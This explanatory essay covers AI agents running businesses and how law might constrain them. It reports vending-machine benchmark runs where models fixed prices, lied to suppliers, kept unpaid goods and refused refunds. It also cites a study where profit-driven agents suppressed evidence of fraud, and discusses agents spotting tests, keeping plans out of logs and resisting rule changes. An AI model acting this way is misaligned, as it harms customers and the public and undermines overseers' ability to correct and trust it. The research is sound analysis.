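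A simple example shows why a one-cent price cut was so tempting. Suppose 30 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest, and divide evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three companies sells 10 bottles a day and makes a profit of $6.50. A company that alone charges $2.14 sells all 30 and makes $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others merely match its price the next day, each company then makes $6.40 a day, so the company that cut first loses only 10 cents a day and stays ahead for 127 days. If the others instead cut their prices to cost for good, it loses $6.50 a day, which wipes out the gain within two days. The cartel needed this harsher punishment, but Opus 5 began by only matching the lower price.

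Customers saved one cent a bottle when Sol broke the agreement. More generally, the agents' bad faith towards each other limited the harm their collusion did to customers, but it protected customers less reliably than honest dealing would have. Some cartels collapsed almost at once, but others, such as Opus 4.8's, held for a while.

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower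 the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A model that stops fixing prices can therefore still be dishonest in the rest of its business.

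### Did misconduct pay?

Dishonest models did not consistently earn more in the solo runs. If they had, a company choosing an agent to run its business would have a reason to prefer a dishonest one. The table gives each model's average balance after a simulated year running the vending machine alone, next to conduct that Andon Labs reported from solo or Arena runs.

| Model | Average solo balance | Reported conduct |
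|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, never joined a cartel |

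The most profitable model, Astra, never lied, but the least profitable one in the table was also well behaved. Skill probably explains most of the ranking. Andon Labs says the best performers tend to work steadily all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Nobody knows whether Astra would have earned more by lying.

Lying could clearly be profitable in single transactions. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it had also been buying from competitors. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount.

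Refusing refunds brought in much less. Over six runs in the July round, Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. The difference was about $108 a run, or 1.5 per cent of what either model ended up with, and Sol still finished first.

GPT-5.5 also finished ahead of Fable 5 in the June Arena while refusing every invitation to collude. Some of its reward for obeying the law may have come from other companies' lawbreaking, because when rivals agree on a high price, a company that stays out can charge slightly less and take their customers. That reward would shrink if every company obeyed the law.

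### Shops with real customers

Agents took advantage of suppliers, customers and each other in the simulations, but in real shops customers often took advantage of the agents.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius by staff, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the shop had lost money by the end of the month.

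Andon Labs had meanwhile placed more machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, run by six different language models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The sales figure is revenue, so it does not show whether any of the machines made a profit.

The operators later gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Claudius held an election to choose the boss's name, and one user persuaded it that people were voting for a human chief executive. According to *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), this user won the post with some friends' help and resigned the next day. The user gained the post by talking to Claudius, whereas an outsider who wants control of an ordinary company has to buy shares or win over a board.

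The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar arrangement in its newsroom in December 2025, with one agent running a kiosk and another acting as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the kiosk ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists had talked the agent into giving away the console, the fish and the rest of its stock. Adding a second agent as a supervisor did not prevent the failure, perhaps because similar models are likely to be deceived in similar ways.

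Andon Labs has since put AI in charge of a physical store with a three-year lease and human employees, and has opened a café in Sweden. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the ventures listed had made a combined 11 sales and lost a total of $1,142. The worst performer, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503.

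These failures may not last. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and average scores in the simulated business have risen steeply, from about $8,000 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to over $15,000 for GPT-6 Astra in September. But the simulation supplies a stream of potential customers, while the new ventures had to find their own and have so far found hardly any. An economy of autonomous companies would need agents that can find customers and also resist groups of people trying to get goods, such as a PlayStation, for free.

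### How far do the results carry over?

The most obvious difference from a real economy is that nobody enforced the law. In the July round, the models could report each other, but every report got the same automatic reply saying it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing further happened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that since there was no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails, doing so would save money and tokens (the units of text that models pay for). A real customer could dispute the card payment, sue or tell other customers. *Vending-Bench 2* lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the influences on sales, but does not mention how the company treated past customers.

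The agents showed knowledge of the law. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 may avoid the offences that are easiest to detect, rather than those that do the most harm.

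An agent's reason for obeying the law matters, because one that obeys only out of fear of punishment will do so only when it is likely enough to be caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, turned down collusion because it valued ethics and integrity above short-term gains. Opus 4.8 seemed to be restrained mainly by fear of the consequences. It considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not list price coordination as an offence, and went ahead. Moravec wanted companies that would behave well even without a court to punish them.

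The prompts rewarded only profit, and some went further. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, an instruction few real companies would put in writing. Such goals also affect agents' behaviour outside vending-machine tests. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where an agent working to maximise company profit found evidence of fraud and violent crime. In most cases the agents suppressed the evidence to protect the company, although some models resisted.

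The models' training, not just the prompt, affected how they interpreted an instruction to make money. Models given the same prompt behaved very differently. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected every cartel that Fable 5 proposed to it.

Agents that suspect they are in a simulation may behave differently than they would in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it might treat real customers better. Suspicion could also make an agent behave better in a test than in an unsupervised business, if it expects someone to be watching. Opus 4.8, for example, sometimes wondered what punishment the designers had programmed into the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers accept that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the evidence is too anecdotal to rank them reliably. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder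 of Andon Labs, still takes the results seriously. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

The Arena also had only three or four sellers, who could easily find and email each other, so collusion was probably easier than in a crowded market. But all the models were playing a game with a known one-year limit, which encourages cheating on partners. These two distortions have opposite effects on collusion, so we can't infer how long a real cartel would last from the number of truces that Opus 5 broke.

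An agent's conduct also depends on whom it deals with. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulated a coffee supply chain in which six agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed the model that ran one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the company that made a proposal and the company that received it. So a model that behaves honestly with honest partners might not do so in a market with a few habitual offenders, and testing one model alone would not reveal this.

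### What happens when someone adds rules?

The cleanest test would be to run the same models in the same market twice, once with a court that deducts fines from their final balances and once without one. The July Arena provides only the run without a court, since management never acted.

Evidence from other settings suggests that plain instructions help somewhat. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI managers treat AI subordinates, a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. In Ng and Shen's barter market, a regulator that imposed penalties helped honest agents only slightly.

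Some newer simulations include laws in the agent's environment. *Law in Silico* (2025) shows an AI company the current laws and any court summons before it acts, but tells it that its sole mission is to maximise capital. The company's profits depend on working hours, safety spending and wages, so it has a clear incentive to break labour law.

*AutoVend* (2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines and fines it for selling expired goods. The prompt lists these fines alongside warehouse rent, labour and the daily fee as things that reduce the company's assets. An agent that took this literally would treat the fines as another business cost and sell an expired sandwich whenever the sale earned more than the expected fine. That is the rational choice for an agent that has not internalised the law.

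Penalties could also backfire on a company that is already losing money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small AI-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that the options available for recovering them were often harmful, including dark-web activities. If that holds more widely, a fine large enough to deter a healthy company could push a struggling one towards another offence.

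## Can obedience to the law be built into the agents?

Moravec's remedy for agents that treat fines as a business cost was internalised law, which would make them want to obey.

### Rules with weights

In Moravec's design, a planner proposes plans and the company carries out the one its scoring modules rate highest. Suppose a company can treat its chemical waste and make a profit of 10, or dump it in a river and make 14. If a module for environmental law subtracts 20 for dumping, that plan scores −6 and the company treats the waste. Because the modules also score simulated events, the company can learn to avoid dumping without ever doing it.

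The weights also settle conflicts between laws. If privacy law (weight 5) requires the company to delete a customer's records and fraud law (weight 8) requires it to keep them, the company keeps them.

But a large enough profit outweighs any finite weight. If dumping made a profit of 40, it would score 20 and the company would dump. Raising the weights can stop the company from doing ordinary business. If injuring someone subtracts 1 million points and each delivery carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury, the expected penalty for a delivery is 100 points, so a company that makes 10 on each delivery will never deliver anything.

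Asimov ranked his laws instead, so a robot considers a lower law only after satisfying those above it. A reader of the science-fiction writer David Brin's blog proposed a corporate version, in which a corporation must first do no harm to human beings, then fulfil its charter, then keep itself viable, for example by maximising profit. Brin remarks that no corporation could comply with the first rule unless someone specified how to measure harm. Without such a measure, the delivery problem gets worse, because no profit can outweigh even the smallest risk.

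Moravec thought that even in his second-generation robots, the conditioning modules would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately", so manufacturers would have to screen them in simulation first. Covering all of corporate law would presumably take far more modules than a household robot needs.

### Law-Following AI

Translating the law into modules may no longer be necessary. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can already reason with some reliability about laws written in ordinary language. The paper proposes giving AI agents a general disposition to obey the law. Such an agent would find the relevant rules, keep track of changes to them and consult lawyers in hard cases. It would refuse to break the law even if its principal, the person it works for, told it to.

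They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. A henchman still obeys many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Suppose a fraud would earn $100,000, the chance of detection is 5 per cent and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000, which is less than the gain, so the henchman commits the fraud. It would refuse if the chance of detection rose above 10 per cent, whereas a law-following agent would refuse even if the chance were zero.

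The distinction comes from legal philosophy. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only to predict what will happen to him. H.L.A. Hart later described an "internal point of view", in which people accept a rule as a standard for guiding and judging their own conduct. Whether an AI can hold such an attitude is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues require only that it act as if it did.

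They expect a healthy demand for henchmen, agents willing to break the law for their principals, because every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for its principal. Public caution may not reduce that demand much. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless they could credibly be made safe, and notes that society has not rejected them.

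The proposal assumes a human principal, but an autonomous company has none. Its agents would instead have to refuse to break the law in pursuit of the company's own goal of profit. Company law offers a model for this. Directors who intentionally make a corporation break the law breach their duty of good faith, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company. In an autonomous company the agents do the directors' job, so the same duty could apply to them.

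O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for compulsory law-following is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they are unsure about private companies. One of their reasons is that a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help, while AI agents that obey even illegal orders would not. The same reasoning applies to autonomous companies, which have no employees who might refuse an illegal order or report it.

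A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier online post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, objected that an AI following human preferences would obey any law that was obviously a good idea. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give several reasons to prefer law: legislatures enact it democratically, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, it is usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. The objection is also weaker for an autonomous company, because the company has no principal whose preferences it could follow and its customers' preferences conflict.

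### Which law, and what if it is unclear?

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers harm to others. They do not want agents to obey every law. Moravec's scheme depends just as much on tax and competition law. Tax evasion and price-fixing can be crimes, but much of the rest of those fields falls outside these priorities.

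The agent must also know whose law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible criteria, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects are. If the servers' location decides, a company can choose its law by moving its servers. Under a rule based on where customers are, a company that sells in 100 countries must keep up with 100 bodies of law, some of which will contradict each other.

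When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own judgement, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent's prediction would have to exclude some factors, because an agent that expects to win by bribing the judge has not shown that its conduct is legal. Courts also rarely hear cases about some rules, which leaves the agent little to base a prediction on.

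A prediction gives only a probability, so somebody must decide how much legal risk an agent may take. The worst case is again that all the companies run the same model, because they would all misread a statute in the same way.

Forbidding the agents to take any legal risk would also do harm. Legislatures write many rules without expecting anyone to enforce them fully, and O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. Courts clarify a statute when someone does something that might be illegal and someone else sues. If no company took legal risks, courts would hear few such cases, and the agents would have to base their predictions on increasingly old decisions.

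### The letter and the spirit

Suppose a government taxes company profits at 30 per cent but, to help small businesses, exempts any company that earns less than $1 million a year. A company with a profit of $50 million owes $15 million. If it divides itself into 51 subsidiaries that earn about $980,000 each, none of them owes anything. Registering them might cost $1,000 each, or $51,000 in all. Every subsidiary has obeyed the statute, so a scoring module that encodes the statute's text deducts nothing from the company's score. Pensioners lose $15 million in tax revenue even though the company has no desire to cheat.

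The legislature might respond by treating companies with a common owner as one company. The planner could then sell the pieces to 51 different owners and hold the business together with contracts. Moravec foresaw "creative interpretations" of this kind, and his period of tuning would consist of many corrections to the law. But a planner may need only minutes to find a way round an amendment that could take the legislature a year to pass. Moravec wrote that, with enough time, a reasoning program will find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness is required", if one exists.

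Simple AI systems already behave this way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained a system to score points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

Many tax systems add a broader rule that lets courts disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Such a rule would apply to the 51 subsidiaries, whatever form their contracts took. But instead of checking a number, which any program can do, the agent would have to judge the purpose of an arrangement as a court would.

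### Why the law is incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that such gaps are unavoidable for the same reasons economists give for gaps in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot verify everything that matters. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, because they expect a judge to know more later than they know now.

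An AI agent's reward function, the formula that scores its actions, has gaps for similar reasons. In one of their examples, a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the formula does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract.

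Listing more objects would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, perhaps the worker should break the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent needs to predict which actions its community would judge wrongful, and to count that judgement against them. Applying a statute that requires "reasonable" care or "fair" dealing takes the same kind of knowledge.

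Some duties are also easier to measure than others, and strong rewards for the measurable ones can crowd out the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics then recommend unnecessary repairs, because the garage can count repairs but can't easily check whether a diagnosis was honest. Economists found that the best contract may weaken the reward for the measurable task. A company's profit is easier to measure than its fairness to customers, so by this reasoning a well-designed company might have to give profit less weight, although a competitor that gave it more could outgrow it.

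### Can language models apply standards?

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including court decisions and ordinary arguments about who was in the wrong. This gives them some of the background knowledge that the box-moving robot lacked. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that the models' legal reasoning has improved quickly. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal AI. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

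Models can also imitate human judgements of what is reasonable. When jurors decide whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution, they give much more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which language models showed the same tendency as jurors. In other comparisons, models sometimes differed from people, and results could vary by model.

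This resemblance to jurors could cause trouble in an economy of autonomous companies. If every company stops taking an expensive precaution, an agent that reasons like a juror will conclude that omitting it is reasonable because the precaution has become rare. One proposed standard for AI has a similar weakness. Under it, an AI's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the average for everyone engaged in the same activity, human or AI. Once only AI agents engage in the activity, the companies' own record sets the standard, so if they all became twice as dangerous, none would be more at fault than before.

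Law differs between countries, so a good test score in one may not carry over to another. Published judgments, which serve as training data, often leave out part of the court's reasoning. Kolt and colleagues think current systems can't yet reliably interpret rules in light of general principles such as justice and fairness, though they expect improvement. Applying the anti-avoidance rule in the tax example requires similar reasoning about purpose.

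Exams and benchmarks measure whether a model knows the law, which a henchman needs to know as much as a law-following agent does. In the vending-machine tests, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and proposed it anyway. Obedience is harder to test than knowledge because, as Kolt and colleagues note, AI systems can sometimes recognise a safety test and sometimes conceal that their goals differ from what their developers intended.

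### Who writes and updates the built-in law?

Moravec expected voters to decide what went into the companies. At present, AI developers write most of the rules their models follow, in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. Kolt and colleagues object that these documents often receive too little public input or scrutiny, and see law as a more legitimate source of rules.

The law also changes. One way to keep an agent up to date is to build in the text of the law and rewrite the agent whenever the text changes. But an agent that wants to satisfy the old rules has a reason to resist new ones, so a company that was "happy to die" for the tax code of 2040 might fight the tax code of 2041. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how a robot that expected its designers to rewrite its reward might withhold information to influence the change. They suggest that people might have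 to buy out a powerful agent, as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms.

The other way is to build in a single instruction to obey whatever law is in force, and let the agent look it up. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law that an agent can consult before it acts. An agent built this way has no built-in reason to preserve the existing law. It might still try to change the law in its favour, since lobbying is generally legal and a weaker law is easier to obey.

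This design also gives great power to whoever controls the current text of the law and its interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. An honest mistake by that judge would spread across the whole economy, whereas human companies might appeal, wait or interpret the ruling differently. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges from around the country should hear such cases first.

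### Would an agent pass the law on to its successor?

Moravec expected his fourth-generation robots to design their own successors, so the built-in law would have to survive many redesigns that no human carried out. Whether it did would depend on which offences the scoring layer counted. If it subtracts points only for the agent's own offences, the agent loses no points by designing a successor that breaks the law, and a lawless successor might earn more. If it subtracts points for every offence the company commits, now or later, the agent has good reason to pass the law on. Even then, the agent might not care whether a company it spins off under the breakup clause obeys the law, because that company's offences are no longer its own.

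The scoring layer could count offences by anyone, but an agent that wanted to minimise all lawbreaking might interfere with other companies, or commit a small crime to prevent a larger one. A simpler remedy is to outlaw creating an agent that does not follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether merely developing or possessing a henchman should be illegal. Under such a law, even an agent that cared only about its own offences would have a reason to build a law-abiding successor.

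Copying errors could remove the constraint even if nobody intended it. Suppose each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of losing the constraint, and nothing restores it. After 100 redesigns, only about 37 per cent of companies would still have it. That would take a century at one redesign a year, but just over eight years at one a month. If an independent inspector examined every new agent and caught nine failures in ten before release, about 90 per cent of companies would still have the constraint after 100 redesigns.

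Hardware could make inspection compulsory. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that would run an AI agent only if a public or private body had certified it as law-following. The certificate would need to cover each new version, since an update could leave an agent's accuracy about the law unchanged but slightly reduce the weight it gives to obeying the law relative to profit.

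## Can a company with no people in it be punished?

An inspector may miss an agent that has lost its built-in respect for the law. The courts would then have to deter it the way they deter most companies now, by making offences unprofitable. Moravec thought that fines, operating restrictions and dissolution would work even on a corporation with no humans in it. Their effect would depend on how much a court could take from the company and how likely the court was to do so.

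### The deterrence condition

For a company that cares only about money, an offence does not pay on average if

p × L ≥ G,

where G is the gain from the offence, p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, and L is the penalty they actually collect. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by dumping its waste illegally, with a 20 per cent chance of detection. The penalty must then be at least $50 million, five times the gain, because the company gets away with four offences in five.

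Now suppose the company has paid out all but $15 million to its owners, and will pay out the proceeds of the offence too. Whether the fine is $50 million or $500 million, a court can collect only $15 million. The expected loss is 20 per cent of $15 million, or $3 million, so dumping still earns the company $7 million on average.

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the penalty that would deter it. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such companies take too little care to avoid accidents. Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the risk of a $50 million accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $2.5 million of expected harm. But a company with $15 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $750,000. That is less than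 the precaution costs, so the company doesn't buy it.

A court can imprison the managers of a company run by people even if the company is judgment-proof, but an autonomous company has nobody to imprison. It can also legally keep its assets out of reach by leasing its computers instead of owning them, mortgaging its property so that the lender gets paid before any victims, or doing its riskiest work through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

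Better detection would help, because a company with $15 million will not commit the $10 million offence if the chance of punishment is at least two in three. Autonomous companies might be easier to catch than companies run by people, because their agents can leave a written record of their reasoning. Soltes thought the logs from the vending-machine tests sometimes read like evidence of a guilty mind. But once courts rely on such logs, agents have a reason to keep their plans out of them.

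### Capital, insurance and founders

The most direct remedy is to make each company keep enough money to pay its penalties. In the example, the company would have to hold $50 million where a court could reach it. If investors could earn 5 percentage points more elsewhere, locking up the extra $35 million would cost $1.75 million a year. A small company might have to close even if its business did far more good than harm, which was Shavell's main reservation about such rules. Existing minimums are far lower. European Union law requires only €25,000 of a public company, which it may then lose in trading. Moravec's breakup clause would also work against a capital rule, because a company with $60 million could split into four companies with $15 million each.

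Compulsory insurance makes a richer party pay for the harm a company does. Suppose every company must carry insurance for $50 million of harm. If the insurer can see what each company does, it will charge one that dumps waste about $10 million more than one that does not, because dumping creates a 20 per cent chance that the insurer must pay out $50 million. The higher premium removes the gain from dumping. If the insurer cannot tell the two apart, it will charge both the same, and insurance makes matters worse because a company that gets caught keeps even the $15 million it would otherwise lose.

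Insurers could examine an AI agent more closely than a human manager, for example by running a copy of it through thousands of simulated temptations, although some agents can tell when they are being tested. Insurance is still better suited to accidents than to crimes. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and many legal systems prohibit insurance against criminal fines. Insurers also rely on most customers not making a claim in any given year. If 100 insured companies run the same agent and its hidden flaw appears in all of them at once, the claims come to $5 billion, which could leave the insurer judgment-proof as well.

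A court could also pursue whoever set the company up. If the founder owed the missing $35 million and could pay it, the total expected loss would return to $10 million. But the founder would bear that added loss, and the agent that decides whether to dump the waste may not take it into account. Founder liability therefore works mainly at the start, by giving the founder a reason to test the agent and leave enough money in the company. It works less well for a company that lasts for decades and redesigns its own agents, because the founder could not have foreseen what they would do. In an economy of autonomous companies, the founder might also be a company with only $15 million, which could not pay the missing $35 million.

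### Penalties for an agent that can be copied

A fine can deter an agent whose goal is to increase the company's bank balance, as it was in the vending-machine tests. An operating ban is easier to escape because it applies only to the company, and a copy of the same agent could enter the market the next day running another company. To ban the agent itself, a registrar would have to decide whether a copy with a slightly different prompt is the same agent.

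Dissolution takes the company's assets and its future business. Suppose the company with $15 million also has customers and a reputation worth another $20 million. Dissolution then costs it $35 million, and a 20 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of $7 million, still less than the $10 million gain. If a copy of the agent can start again elsewhere and win back half the business, the loss falls to $25 million and the expected loss to $5 million. These lower figures assume the agent values what its copies earn; if it values only this company, the loss is still $35 million.

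The authorities could try to delete every copy of the agent, but they might not find them all. The same model may also be running thousands of law-abiding companies that differ from the offender only in a page of instructions. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* summarises an analysis of Argentina's bill on automated companies by researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. They warn that an AI system can run in many instances at once, which makes it harder to apply controls designed for people.

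### Which AI did it?

A court must also work out whom to punish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. You let an AI agent speed up your home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which feed data to a network-mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because your home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, the surviving ones insist they followed your instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

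Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a human, so that a court can ask whether that person was at fault. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into separate, lasting units, each with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm.

They argue that thin identity is not enough, using the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart may deserve blame if a manager ordered the killings or ignored clear warnings. But usually only the employee knows the plan and can easily stop it, so the law needs a way to deter the employee directly. An AI agent is in a similar position if it develops its own goals that its user can't see. Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

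One proposed solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, an autonomous company that must have identifiable human owners. Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate, and an act legally counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. A managing AI holds the certificate and can give its subordinates limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $1,000. Investigators can use the certificate to find the human owners, who are responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

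Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone having to count the AIs. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and whoever holds an A-corp's certificate controls both. A managing AI that gave the certificate to an agent with other aims could lose everything, so it has reason to audit its subordinates and test new ones. A-corps that choose badly will tend to run out of money and disappear. Each survivor should behave like one agent with one set of goals, which a court can deter by taking the company's assets, however many copies it contains.

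This solves the counting problem for contracts and payments, which are worthless without a certificate. It helps less with hacking, fraud or dumping waste, which an offender can do without signing anything. An A-corp could run an uncertified copy to break into a competitor's computers and keep the benefits. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs and their users to hide their tracks, and note that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. They do not think voluntary adoption will be enough, so they propose legal requirements for access to things most agents need, such as computing power and American markets.

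Even a perfect certificate only identifies the company to punish. If that company has only $15 million, the $10 million offence is still profitable. Two A-corps run by copies with the same goals could also move money between them so that the one taking the risks always has little to lose. Courts can already reverse some transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors, but they have to find the transfers first.

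### The memberless company

An A-corp must still have human owners. Existing law in the United States may allow a company with no people in it, although Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human. The law professor Shawn Bayern found a way around such rules in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), which needs no board of directors. Its owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a contract, the operating agreement.

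A person creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The company still owns its property, and its agreement still gives legal force to the AI's decisions.

A company usually dissolves when it has no members. Under a model act that many states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act lists the rules that an agreement may not change and the 90-day rule is not among them. If a court disagreed, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other, so that both always had a member but no human owned either.

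In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that this reading strains the statutes, which legislatures wrote for companies with members. A judge might well agree that a rule about what happens when the last member leaves was meant to allow time to find a new one, not to let a company continue indefinitely without members. A bank that must identify the people behind an account may also refuse to open one for the company, and a state legislature could close the loophole by adding one sentence to its statute.

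Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wanted such companies banned. Arbel and colleagues report his view that companies run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime. He also feared that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. In a memberless company, the founder has left and there are no owners, so a victim can claim only against the assets the company still holds.

### Argentina's bill

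In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would openly recognise such companies and replace the general companies law, in force since 1972. Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, described the idea in the *Financial Times* on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, they proposed a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. They called limited liability a precondition for AI systems that use their own judgement in unpredictable surroundings.

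The bill uses two legal forms. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes article 14, which defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name. According to the University of Buenos Aires researchers, the original text also allowed AI agents to sit on the board in place of people.

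The other form is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs partly or wholly on rules written into software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. It would have more people attached to it than an automated company, though it sounds more autonomous. It must have human administrators, identify its members, and have a promoter, the person who signs the founding document. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. But this liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it would not help someone the company harmed a year later.

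El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* notes that article 14 provides only that an automated company answers with its own assets for the damage its systems cause. So the company in the earlier example, with $15 million and a $50 million penalty, would also be judgment-proof under article 14. Sturzenegger told senators that he saw no problem, because automated companies would be subject to the same liability rules as ordinary share companies, but those rules developed for companies whose managers can go to prison.

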